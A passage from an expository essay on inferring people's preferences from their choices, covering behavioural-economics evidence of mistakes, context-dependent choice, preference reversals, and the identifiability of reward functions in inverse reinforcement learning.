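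Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove a general version of this in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*. If the chance of doing a task never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of impatience, some distribution of daily benefits would produce the same pattern, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. Steinhardt and Evans could learn about Alice's impatience because they fixed the cost of working at 1 every day. If an observer lets that cost vary, as econometricians do when they add preference shocks, the observer can no longer tell from the timing of her work whether she is impatient.

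### Using bets to find mistakes

If timing isn't enough, a researcher can look for choices that reveal a mistake more directly. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose using bets. The researcher makes a weak assumption about what someone wants, such as that she likes money equally whichever way a coin lands, and infers her beliefs from her bets. If those beliefs don't match the real odds, the researcher has found a mistake and can use it to interpret the person's other choices.

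Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives an example. A woman sees a fair coin land heads three times, then chooses between two bets on the next flip. One pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, which is worse at the true odds. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and if she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. The natural explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

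After three heads, she is also offered fruit. She can have either five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, or four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She takes the second offer. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she is giving up some fruit for what she believes is a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples. An observer who assumed she made no mistake would have to suppose that she enjoys betting against recent flips, and would learn nothing about which fruit she prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin describe such preferences as revealed by behaviour but not implemented by it.

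The same approach works for beliefs about one's own behaviour. Suppose a researcher asks someone whether she will exercise or watch television tomorrow, and promises her a few pence if she does what she says. She bets on exercise but always watches television, and when she can commit herself in advance, she chooses exercise. Kőszegi and Rabin think she probably wants to exercise but overestimates her self-control. A researcher can't tell from the gym member's evenings at home whether she simply prefers to stay in, but these extra choices might show it.

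However, if she does exercise on a quarter of evenings, she may bet on exercise to give herself an extra reason to go, without expecting to win. A more serious problem is that a researcher can be sure that someone has made a mistake without knowing which choice was mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic and would commit herself to this if she could. During labour she asks for one. Perhaps she wants a natural birth and gives in to immediate pain, in which case it would have been best to hold her to her plan. Or perhaps she couldn't appreciate beforehand how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is the right one. Both explanations fit what she did, so a researcher would need other evidence to choose between them, such as whether women who have already given birth make more accurate predictions.

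### How much time on the phone is a mistake?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated the size of a mistake of this kind. In the spring of 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day. They offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own phone use. The limits took effect the next day and were usually hard to override.

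People wanted the limits. The surveys encouraged them to match their limits to their ideal use, but nobody paid them to set any. Even so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This is hard to explain if people always expect to use their phones as much as they think best.

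In Allcott and colleagues' model, a person thinks in advance that $x$ hours of use will have utility $u(x)$. When the time comes, she chooses as if the utility were $u(x) + \gamma x$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. To estimate $\gamma$, they compare the effects of the payment and the limits. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so they calculate that reducing use by one hour a day would take a payment of about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If the limits removed temptation and did nothing else, temptation has the same effect as a subsidy of $24.3/60 \times 2.68$, or about $1.09 an hour.

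Temptation also builds habits. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received them still used their phones 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks they used them 12 minutes a day less. Allcott and colleagues estimate from this that habit roughly doubles the long-run effect of temptation, from 24 minutes a day to 48. They conclude that people would use these apps 31 per cent less if they had no self-control problems. Contrary to the model's prediction that limits would become more effective as habits weakened, their effect declined slightly.

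The estimate measures a mistake only if the preferences people have in advance are the right ones, which the phone records can't establish. Someone might set a limit on her phone use each morning, then find in the evening that she is more tired than she expected and would benefit from half an hour of videos. The model will count that half-hour as temptation, but as with the woman in labour, the earlier plan may have been the mistake.

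The surveys give the assumption some support. Both treatments led people to report fewer signs of addiction and a closer match between their actual and ideal use, and the benefits were larger for those who had wanted to cut down at the start. But people report their ideal use while taking a survey, which is closer to planning than to scrolling. The payments slightly improved a broader measure of well-being, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

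Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate that app overuse costs the average user about $4.62 over three weeks, but they stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from it. In their original study, they said they couldn't do a full welfare analysis because they didn't know how less use would affect people in the long run. After several months of less use, people might enjoy more peace of mind, or they might miss their friends.

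### Who decides what counts as an error

In each of these methods, the researcher decides which departures from a model are errors. Allcott and colleagues measure error against what a person wants in advance. Evans and colleagues measure it against her undiscounted utility, as though a reward next year should count as much as a reward today. These standards can lead to different conclusions. With a $k$ of 1.5, the gym member's trip is worth 1 without discounting, 0.1 from Sunday's point of view and −0.2 on Monday. If each trip also cost her a further 0.5 when she set out, going would still be better without discounting, but on Sunday she would plan to stay at home. The researcher can't tell from her behaviour which standard to use, because the same choices fit many combinations of rewards and errors.

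Some researchers make this decision openly. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of work in which economists model both people's welfare and whatever leads them to choose unwisely, which sometimes includes preferences that the economist judges irrelevant to welfare. An economist could exclude a craving on these grounds without finding any false belief or miscalculation behind it.

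Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about a smoker named Bob, who would carry on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would start again. A model in which he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in many circumstances, but most people would hesitate to say that he values it, because of what they know about addiction from other sources. An IRL algorithm doesn't include that knowledge unless a researcher builds it in.

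Kőszegi and Rabin's *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) replies that every method of inferring welfare from choice needs assumptions that choices can't test, even with unlimited data. Suppose a man always eats the sweets in his house and never throws them away. Even if he is perfectly rational, he might be happier if they had never been there, but dislike throwing them out because he would be admitting that he can't resist them. An economist who concludes that he is better off with the sweets has assumed otherwise. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that assuming rationality avoids judgements about welfare, but it doesn't show that a particular judgement about error is correct.

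The researcher could instead ask people which of their choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them an incentive to answer carefully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, those choices were errors by a standard they had accepted. Given a chance to reconsider, many participants changed their choices to fit the rule.

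This is the best support for the third view, because the person and the researcher agree about what went wrong. But the participants were reconsidering abstract lotteries, with both the rule and the choice in front of them. The gym member's disagreement with herself is harder to settle. On Sunday she might call her evenings at home a mistake, and on Monday night she might say that she needed the rest. A researcher who counts only Sunday's answer assumes that it expresses a ranking she still holds on Monday, and critics of the third view doubt that such a ranking always exists.

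## Fourth view: rankings depend on context, so there may be no single one to recover

On the fourth view, the woman may rank the gym above the sofa on Sunday and the sofa above the gym on Monday, and be right on both days. If so, a researcher who corrects her choices for error to find a single underlying ranking is looking for something that doesn't exist. Defenders of this view need examples of choices that no single ranking explains and that are hard to blame on error.

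### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, because it would be rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura discuss this example at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008).

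Neither choice seems unreasonable, but together they violate condition α. If someone picks an option from a menu, this condition requires her to pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest picks this apple from "nothing, this apple or that apple", but refuses it when the menu is "nothing or this apple". Her choices also violate Samuelson's weak axiom.

No fixed reward for an apple can fit both taking nothing when the basket holds one apple and taking an apple when it holds two. The first choice requires taking nothing to have a higher reward than taking an apple, while the second requires taking an apple to have at least as high a reward as taking nothing.

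Adding random noise doesn't help much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that under the softmax rule, the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose she takes a lone apple one time in twenty. When there are two apples, the odds of each against nothing are still 1 to 19, so the model predicts that she will take one with a probability of 2/21, or about 10 per cent. In fact, she almost always takes one.

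### Tea, cocaine and newspapers

In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu makes him reject tea, although he doesn't want the cocaine.

This case poses little threat to the idea of a single ranking. Bossert and Suzumura explain it with four outcomes, which the man ranks from best to worst: tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine. The longer menu changes what he believes about the house, but his ranking of the outcomes stays the same. A researcher who models the man's beliefs as well as his rewards can predict both choices.

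Information can't explain every case. Sen also imagines a reader who might buy the government's newspaper when several papers are on sale, but who boycotts it after the government bans the others. She objects to the ban, and buying the paper would now mean going along with it, though she may have learned nothing new about the paper itself. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues more generally that people's preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing.

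A researcher who assumes these people rank only apples or newspapers will therefore misunderstand them. But each has a steady concern, with politeness or with a free press, and knowing it lets us explain the change in behaviour. The fourth view gets better support from people whose choices change when nothing they care about seems to have changed.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

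In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) looked for such changes using pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each bet would pay about $3.95 on average.

In their first experiment, 173 students said which imaginary bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the students, 127 set a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

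These answers can't come from a single ranking. Suppose a student chose the safe bet over the risky one, but would sell the safe bet for $4 and the risky one for $6. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, and she prefers more money to less, then she ranks the risky bet higher, which contradicts her choice.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments. In the second, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They went through the choices and the prices three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider.

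| Experiment | Participants | Price | Chose safe bet, priced risky bet higher | Chose risky bet, priced safe bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the times participants chose that bet. If carelessness were the only cause, we would expect reversals to be about as common in both directions, but in each experiment they were more common after participants chose the safe bet. Students in the first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. Those who chose the safe bet gave ratings just as high when they later contradicted themselves as when they didn't, so they probably weren't close to indifferent.

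The third experiment gave students a reason to state their prices honestly. The experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, she sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise she played it. If she asked for too much, she could miss an offer she would have liked, and if she asked for too little, she could sell the bet for less than it was worth to her.

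Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino as among the students. Economists were sceptical, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They added real payments and took more care to rule out confusion, but the reversals persisted. By their measure, payment made reversals more common, though economists have since questioned that measure.

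People can become more consistent in some conditions. Collins and James (2015) note that James Cox and David Grether made reversals less common in 1996. In another experiment, people could learn about the bets before they played, and those who chose the safe bet then also priced it higher on average. This is some evidence that people can arrive at a single ranking with practice, but it doesn't show that they had that ranking beforehand.

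### Which answer is the mistake?

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people arrive at prices and choices. When people price a bet, they start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

A defender of the third view can use this explanation to argue that the prices are wrong and the choices reveal the real ranking. In the first experiment, students' asking prices for the risky bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected payout, which does look like a failure to adjust.

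In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected which bet people priced higher, but had almost no correlation with which one they chose. The relative size of the possible losses strongly affected their choices, but not the prices they set. Someone with a single ranking would give the prizes and the losses the same importance in both tasks.

This matters for a researcher who combines several kinds of feedback, as Jeon and colleagues propose. He might infer from a student's choices alone that she prefers the safe bet, and from her prices alone that she prefers the risky one. If he puts both kinds of data into one softmax model, which bet ranks higher may depend on how many questions of each kind he asked.

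### The inner rational agent

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized the general practice of correcting choices for error. They argued that economists who do this imagine a rational agent inside each person, with a consistent ranking, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts the person's choices. The economist tries to work out what the inner agent wants. But psychologists haven't found such an agent, and economists rarely explain how its ranking would arise.

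Their argument is clearest in the example of a man who takes cake when the cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he had full information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control, we still couldn't say which he would take. He may feel more like eating whatever he sees first, and reasoning perfectly from that feeling need not change it. Removing his errors will produce a single ranking only if he already had one.

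A defender can reply that economists can correct a particular mistake without assuming an inner agent. If the woman stays at home because she wrongly believes the bus won't come, a friend can tell her the timetable and see what she does. The gambler who thinks tails is due has a false belief about the coin, whether or not she has a complete ranking of everything she might win. The people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who revised their choices to fit rules they had endorsed seem to care about being consistent.

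This reply is good when we can identify the error without already knowing the ranking. It is less convincing in the cafeteria, where the man has no false belief to correct. A wish to be consistent also doesn't determine which choice should change. The student with the two bets could remove the contradiction by lowering her price for the risky bet or by switching her choice to it, and she may be working out her ranking for the first time as she decides.

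### Values that one number can't combine

Even within a given context, a person may have no ranking at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*.

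Being unable to rank two options is different from thinking they are equally good. Suppose a person is deciding whether to stay or leave. Out of ten, staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and leaving scores 3 and 7. If she ranks one option above another only when it is better in one respect and no worse in the other, she can't rank these two. Suppose the security score for staying then rises from 2 to 2.5. If the options had been equally good, this small improvement would have made staying better, but she still can't rank them.

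A researcher who gives each option a single number can't represent her position, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If he adds the scores, both options start at 10, and the improvement puts staying ahead at 10.5. If he weights the scores differently, one option is ahead from the start.

Her behaviour will tend to hide the problem, because she has to either stay or leave. Sen makes the general point that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. An observer who assumes she is maximising a reward will treat whatever she does as evidence of a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

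A single number can still be useful. Drivers often trade minutes against scenery with little trouble, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. For harder choices, they suggest alternatives such as a reward with several components, one for each value. They also propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these judgements as far as she can, and then decides. How she combines them may depend on the context, and she may leave some pairs of options unranked.

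This model suggests a more moderate version of the fourth view. The woman may have no fixed overall ranking of her evenings, even though her views about particular aspects of them stay the same. On both Sunday and Monday she may think that the gym is healthier and the sofa more restful, but give health and rest different weights on the two days.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single number leaves out the reasons behind a preference. Suppose two people give a film the same score, one for its photography and the other for its jokes. We can't tell from the scores which of them would like the director's next film, a beautifully shot tragedy. A researcher could add features for photography and jokes, and infer a weight for each. But some things people value are harder to turn into features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the person being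 helped was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. And even with good features, we can't learn from the weights how someone would justify the trade-off.

### Valuing one thing for the sake of another

Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can represent that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu but, as de Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), not that she values the first because of the second. An observer who sees her get the vaccine might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself.

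De Font-Reaulx proposes to calculate the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes, in the person's view, to the chances of other things she cares about. If Miriam cares only about whether she gets the flu, the value of being vaccinated is

$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = V(\text{flu}) \times \left[\,P(\text{flu} \mid \text{vaccinated}) - P(\text{flu} \mid \text{not vaccinated})\,\right],$$

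where being free of flu counts as zero. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 6. If she became immune to flu, it would be worth nothing. An observer who had inferred a reward of 6 for the vaccination itself would still expect her to get it.

One reply is that inverse reinforcement learning can already represent this information. The researcher can give the flu a reward of −100 and the vaccination zero, and use the transition law to represent how vaccination affects the risk of flu. The value $Q$ of getting vaccinated then comes entirely from avoiding the flu. The gym table works the same way, since the woman travels only for the workout. De Font-Reaulx agrees that a world model, meaning a model of what leads to what, can represent these relations.

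The reply largely succeeds for means and ends, provided that the researcher uses the person's own beliefs about what leads to what. If Miriam thinks the vaccine is useless and gets it only to please her employer, a researcher who relies on the medical facts will misinterpret her choice. The researcher also has to decide where to put the reward, because a reward of 6 for being vaccinated and one of −100 for the flu both fit a single visit to the clinic.

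Some reasons aren't about means and ends. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone may value her family as part of a flourishing life. This differs from valuing a vaccine because it prevents a later illness. A transition law describes only what follows what, so a researcher would have to represent the relation of part to whole in some other way. Edelman and colleagues think that utility functions could include such reasons only with impractically many states.

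De Font-Reaulx himself thinks people's values fit together well enough for others to predict them, and he isn't arguing that people lack stable rankings. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. If this is right, some apparent changes in what people want are only changes in their beliefs about how to get it. But changes in belief don't explain the results with the two bets, since the students knew the prizes and the odds in both tasks.

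### Putting the context into the description

The usual way to defend a single ranking is to describe the options more fully. The dinner guest chooses between taking the last apple and leaving it, or between taking one of two apples and leaving both, rather than between an apple and nothing in each case. In a Markov decision process, the number of apples can be part of the state. If leaving the fruit has a reward of 0, taking one of two apples has a reward of 1, and taking the last apple has a reward of −1, her behaviour is optimal in both cases.

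IRL researchers often have to include context in the state. A reward depends only on the present state and action, so it can't represent someone's wish to keep a promise unless the state includes the fact that she made one.

Bossert and Suzumura have another solution, which treats an apple as the same option on every menu. They add a list of the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require only that the person's choice be at least as good as everything the norm allows. When one apple is left, politeness forbids her to take it, so we can't infer from her leaving it how much she likes apples. When there are two, she takes one, so she ranks an apple at least as high as nothing. Both solutions fit her behaviour, but in the earlier one she thinks it better to leave the last apple, while in Bossert and Suzumura's she may want it and hold back.

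However, a researcher who can add any detail he likes can explain any behaviour. Suppose he includes the date and time in the state, so that no state ever occurs twice. He can then give a reward of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. Whatever she did is then optimal, because she collects the highest possible reward at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar trick with someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to any other explains the purchases perfectly, but it doesn't show whether the buyer likes apples.

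The test for consistent purchases becomes empty in the same way. The woman who paid for gym visits and films failed it because of what she bought in weeks 2 and 3. If a film in week 3 is a different good from a film in week 2, she never had the chance to buy the same bundle twice, and the contradiction disappears, as would any other. Bossert and Suzumura's method has the same weakness if the researcher can choose the norms freely, because he could suppose that a norm forbade everything she didn't choose. They put no limit on the norms because they offer a general method, and they don't claim that every norm is reasonable.

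Someone therefore has to decide which differences count. Thoma's rule, from the debate about behaviourism, includes any feature that would change the person's choice. By that rule, "the safe bet when choosing" and "the safe bet when setting a price" are different options, and nobody in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments was inconsistent. But we can then no longer use a person's prices to predict her choices. The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule in 1991, which treats two options as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding rudeness is a sensible reason to care whether an apple is the last one. The order of names on a ballot may change how someone votes, but it hardly seems a reason to prefer a candidate. Under this rule, choices can still be inconsistent, but the researcher has to judge what is rational, and he can't get that judgement from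 the choices.

He can partly test his description of the guest's concern by using it to predict her other choices. If she cares about not taking the last one, she should also leave the last slice of cake. If she takes it, he has misdescribed her concern. Even a sensible description can fail this kind of test. In 1996, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner modelled politeness as never taking the best item unless there is another just as good. Bossert and Suzumura object that if one apple and one orange remain, a guest who likes apples best has no reason to think taking the orange is polite, because everyone else may prefer oranges.

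However, successful predictions show only that a difference affects what someone chooses. The position of the cake on the counter may predict what the man in the cafeteria eats as reliably as the number of apples predicts what the guest does, and a caterer can include both in the state to forecast demand. To treat either as part of what the person values, we would need another reason, perhaps that the person would defend the rule if asked. The guest might defend hers, but the man might laugh at his.

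For the gym member, it depends on which difference the researcher adds. If he adds tiredness to the state, she can have one ranking that favours the gym when she is rested and the sofa when she is exhausted, and she might accept this as a fair account of what she thinks. But perhaps she knew on Sunday exactly how tired she would be on Monday, and still thought that she should go. Then the only difference left to add is the day on which she makes the judgement. The researcher can remove the contradiction by treating "Monday evening, as judged on Sunday" and "Monday evening, as judged on Monday" as separate options, but he then no longer has a single ranking of what she could do on Monday evening.

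## What choices reveal when the person is assumed rational

Suppose none of these difficulties arises. The gym member has one ranking that never changes, she knows the timetable, and she always takes the best action given her rewards and preference shocks. The observer knows her discount factor and the scale of the shocks, and he has an unlimited record of her evenings. This record still doesn't *identify* her reward function, as econometricians use the term, because more than one reward function is consistent with it. The observer can't even tell whether she goes out for the workout or for the bus ride.

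### Only differences between actions

Under the softmax rule, choice probabilities depend only on differences in $Q$. With the rewards in the original table and shocks of scale 1, she travels on 53 per cent of the evenings she starts at home, so the observer can work out that travelling has a $Q$ about 0.12 higher than staying. He can't tell whether the two values are 6.92 and 6.80, or 0.12 and 0, and a longer record would only help him estimate the difference more precisely.

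She has only one action at the gym, so he learns nothing from her behaviour there. He therefore has to infer three rewards from one number.

### Reward shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of changing a reward function without changing behaviour, now called *reward shaping*. Give each state any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

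At each step, the agent gains the potential of the state it is in and loses the discounted potential of the state it moves to. One step later it gains back what it lost. Along any path, everything cancels except the potential at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\Phi(s_t) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\right] = \Phi(s_0).$$

Every plan that starts from the same state gains the same amount, so the best plan does not change. In the model with shocks, every $Q(s,a)$ rises by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the softmax rule.

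Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that nothing else about the reward is ambiguous in dynamic discrete choice. Suppose two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities. In each state, their $Q$ values must then differ by the same amount for every action. Call this amount $\Phi(s)$. The values of the states, given by the log-sum, also differ by $\Phi(s)$. Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other gives

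$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s'),$$

which is reward shaping. The observer therefore has one free number for every state, however much data he collects.

In the gym example, let the potential be 0 at home and −2 at the gym. The reward for travelling becomes $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, the reward for the workout becomes $2 - 2 = 0$, and the reward for staying in remains 0. The original rewards describe a man who dislikes the bus ride and likes the workout, while the new ones describe a man who enjoys the ride and gets nothing from the workout. A round trip is worth 0.8 to either man when he sets out. Both travel every time without shocks and on 53 per cent of evenings with them.

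### When the bus becomes unreliable

Now suppose that half of all trips fail and return the passenger to his home. Without shocks, the man who likes the ride still travels every evening. A failed trip gives him his ride, and he can set out again the next evening. If $V$ is the value of being at home, then

$$V = 0.8 + 0.9\left[\,0.5\,V + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V\,\right],$$

so $V$ is about 5.52, up from 4.21. For the man who likes the workout, always setting out is now worth about −0.69, as calculated earlier, and he stays at home. An observer with a complete record of both men before the change had no evidence that they would react differently.

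The shocks reduce the difference but don't remove it. The man who likes the ride would travel on 60 per cent of the evenings he starts at home, and the man who likes the workout would travel on 42 per cent.

A third reward function fits the same record and predicts no change at all. As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out, the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward that fits perfectly. To check this, set $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and suppose that every state has a value of zero. Then $Q$ equals $r$, and the log-sum is

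$$\log \sum_a e^{\log \pi(a \mid s)} = \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0,$$

as supposed. The softmax rule then gives back the policy. This argument doesn't use the transition law, so the same reward predicts the same behaviour however unreliable the bus becomes.

| Reward function | Stay | Travel | Workout | Travels if the bus is reliable | Travels if half the trips fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
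| Likes the workout | 0 | −1 | 2 | 53% | 42% |
| Likes the ride | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 53% | 60% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.76 | −0.63 | 0 | 53% | 53% |

Any of these reward functions can summarise past choices, but if the reward is meant to be a hidden cause of those choices, at most one can be right, and the record doesn't show which. Inverse reinforcement learning is usually preferred to imitation because a reward function should transfer better to new settings than a copy of the old behaviour, but the logarithm of the policy is a reward function that transfers no better.

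### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by normalisation. They assume they know the reward of one action, which Kang calls the anchor action, in every state. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this assumption determines the rewards of all the other actions.

This doesn't help in the gym table, because the workout is the only action at the gym. If the observer sets the workout's reward to 2, he will infer −1 for the journey, and if he sets it to 0, he will infer 0.8, so he has to assume what he is trying to find out.

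Suppose instead she can also turn round at the gym door and go straight home. He assumes that turning round, like staying in, has a reward of 0. In a longer record, she stays in on 45.1 per cent of the evenings she starts at home, and turns round on 11.9 per cent of her visits to the gym.

The softmax rule says that $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. For the anchor action $a_0$, whose reward is zero, $Q$ is just the discounted value of what follows. This gives an equation for $V$ that contains no unknown rewards:

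$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_0)\,V(s') - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s).$$

Solving $V(\text{home}) = 0.9\,V(\text{home}) - \log 0.451$ gives home a value of about 7.96. The gym's value is $0.9 \times 7.96 - \log 0.119$, or about 9.30. The observer can find each $Q$ by adding $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the value of the state, then find the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q$. The reward is about −1 for the journey and 2 for the workout.

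Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward function that satisfies it will fit any behaviour. That is true of behaviour already recorded, but for forecasts the anchor can be a substantial assumption about what someone likes. Suppose she feels foolish when she turns round, so that the real reward for turning round is −1. Her other real rewards are then 1 for the workout and −0.1 for the journey. The observer has overestimated her liking for exercise by a factor of two and her dislike of the bus by a factor of ten, and the data show no sign of the error. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that an error in the assumed level distorts the estimated rewards by a shaping term.

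Geng and colleagues suggest using inaction as the anchor, the choice whose value the observer assumes is always the same. Their best example is a firm that decides not to enter a market, since it earns no profit there. An evening at home is a worse candidate because it may be restful after a hard day and dull after an easy one.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some fixed policy, rather than assume the reward of a single action. A researcher might get this average from separate data that include rewards, such as a firm's profits. The normalisation then rests on evidence, although that evidence has to come from outside the choices.

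### Watching the same person in two environments

The observer could also wait for the bus to become unreliable. If the person then travels on 42 per cent of evenings, she likes the workout, and if she travels on 60 per cent, she likes the ride.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch worked out in 2021 when this method succeeds. Suppose the same reward function governs behaviour in two environments, with transition laws $p_1$ and $p_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. An ambiguity survives both records only if it counts as reward shaping in both environments. That requires potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ such that, for every state and action,

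$$\Phi_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi_1(s') = \Phi_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi_2(s').$$

If this equation holds only when at least one potential is the same in every state, the two records together determine the reward up to a constant. Choices cannot reveal that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour in these models.

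This condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the equation go in a matrix with two columns for each state, and the paper proves that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. The gym example has two states, so its matrix has four columns and needs a rank of three, which it has with one reliable and one unreliable bus.

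We can also see directly why it passes. If staying in has a reward of 0, every reward function that fits the first record gives $-1 + 0.9k$ to the journey and $2 - k$ to the workout, for some number $k$. When half the trips fail, the expected reward from setting out, including the discounted workout, is

$$-1 + 0.9k + 0.45(2 - k) = -0.1 + 0.45k.$$

Each value of $k$ therefore predicts a different chance of travelling, and the second record shows which is right.

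Observing two people with different discount factors can serve the same purpose if they share a reward function and the observer knows how patient each one is. Suppose a less patient member discounts at 0.5. This member would travel on 59 per cent of evenings with the rewards of the man who likes the ride, but on only 43 per cent with the rewards of the man who likes the workout, because the workout comes later.

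Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on simulated experts whose rewards they had chosen. In one test, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and its moves sometimes took it to the wrong square. They observed experts in two versions of the grid with different error rates and recovered the reward up to a constant, as their theorem implies. Such simulations can check the mathematics and the algorithm, but not whether two real people, or one person at two times, share the same reward function.

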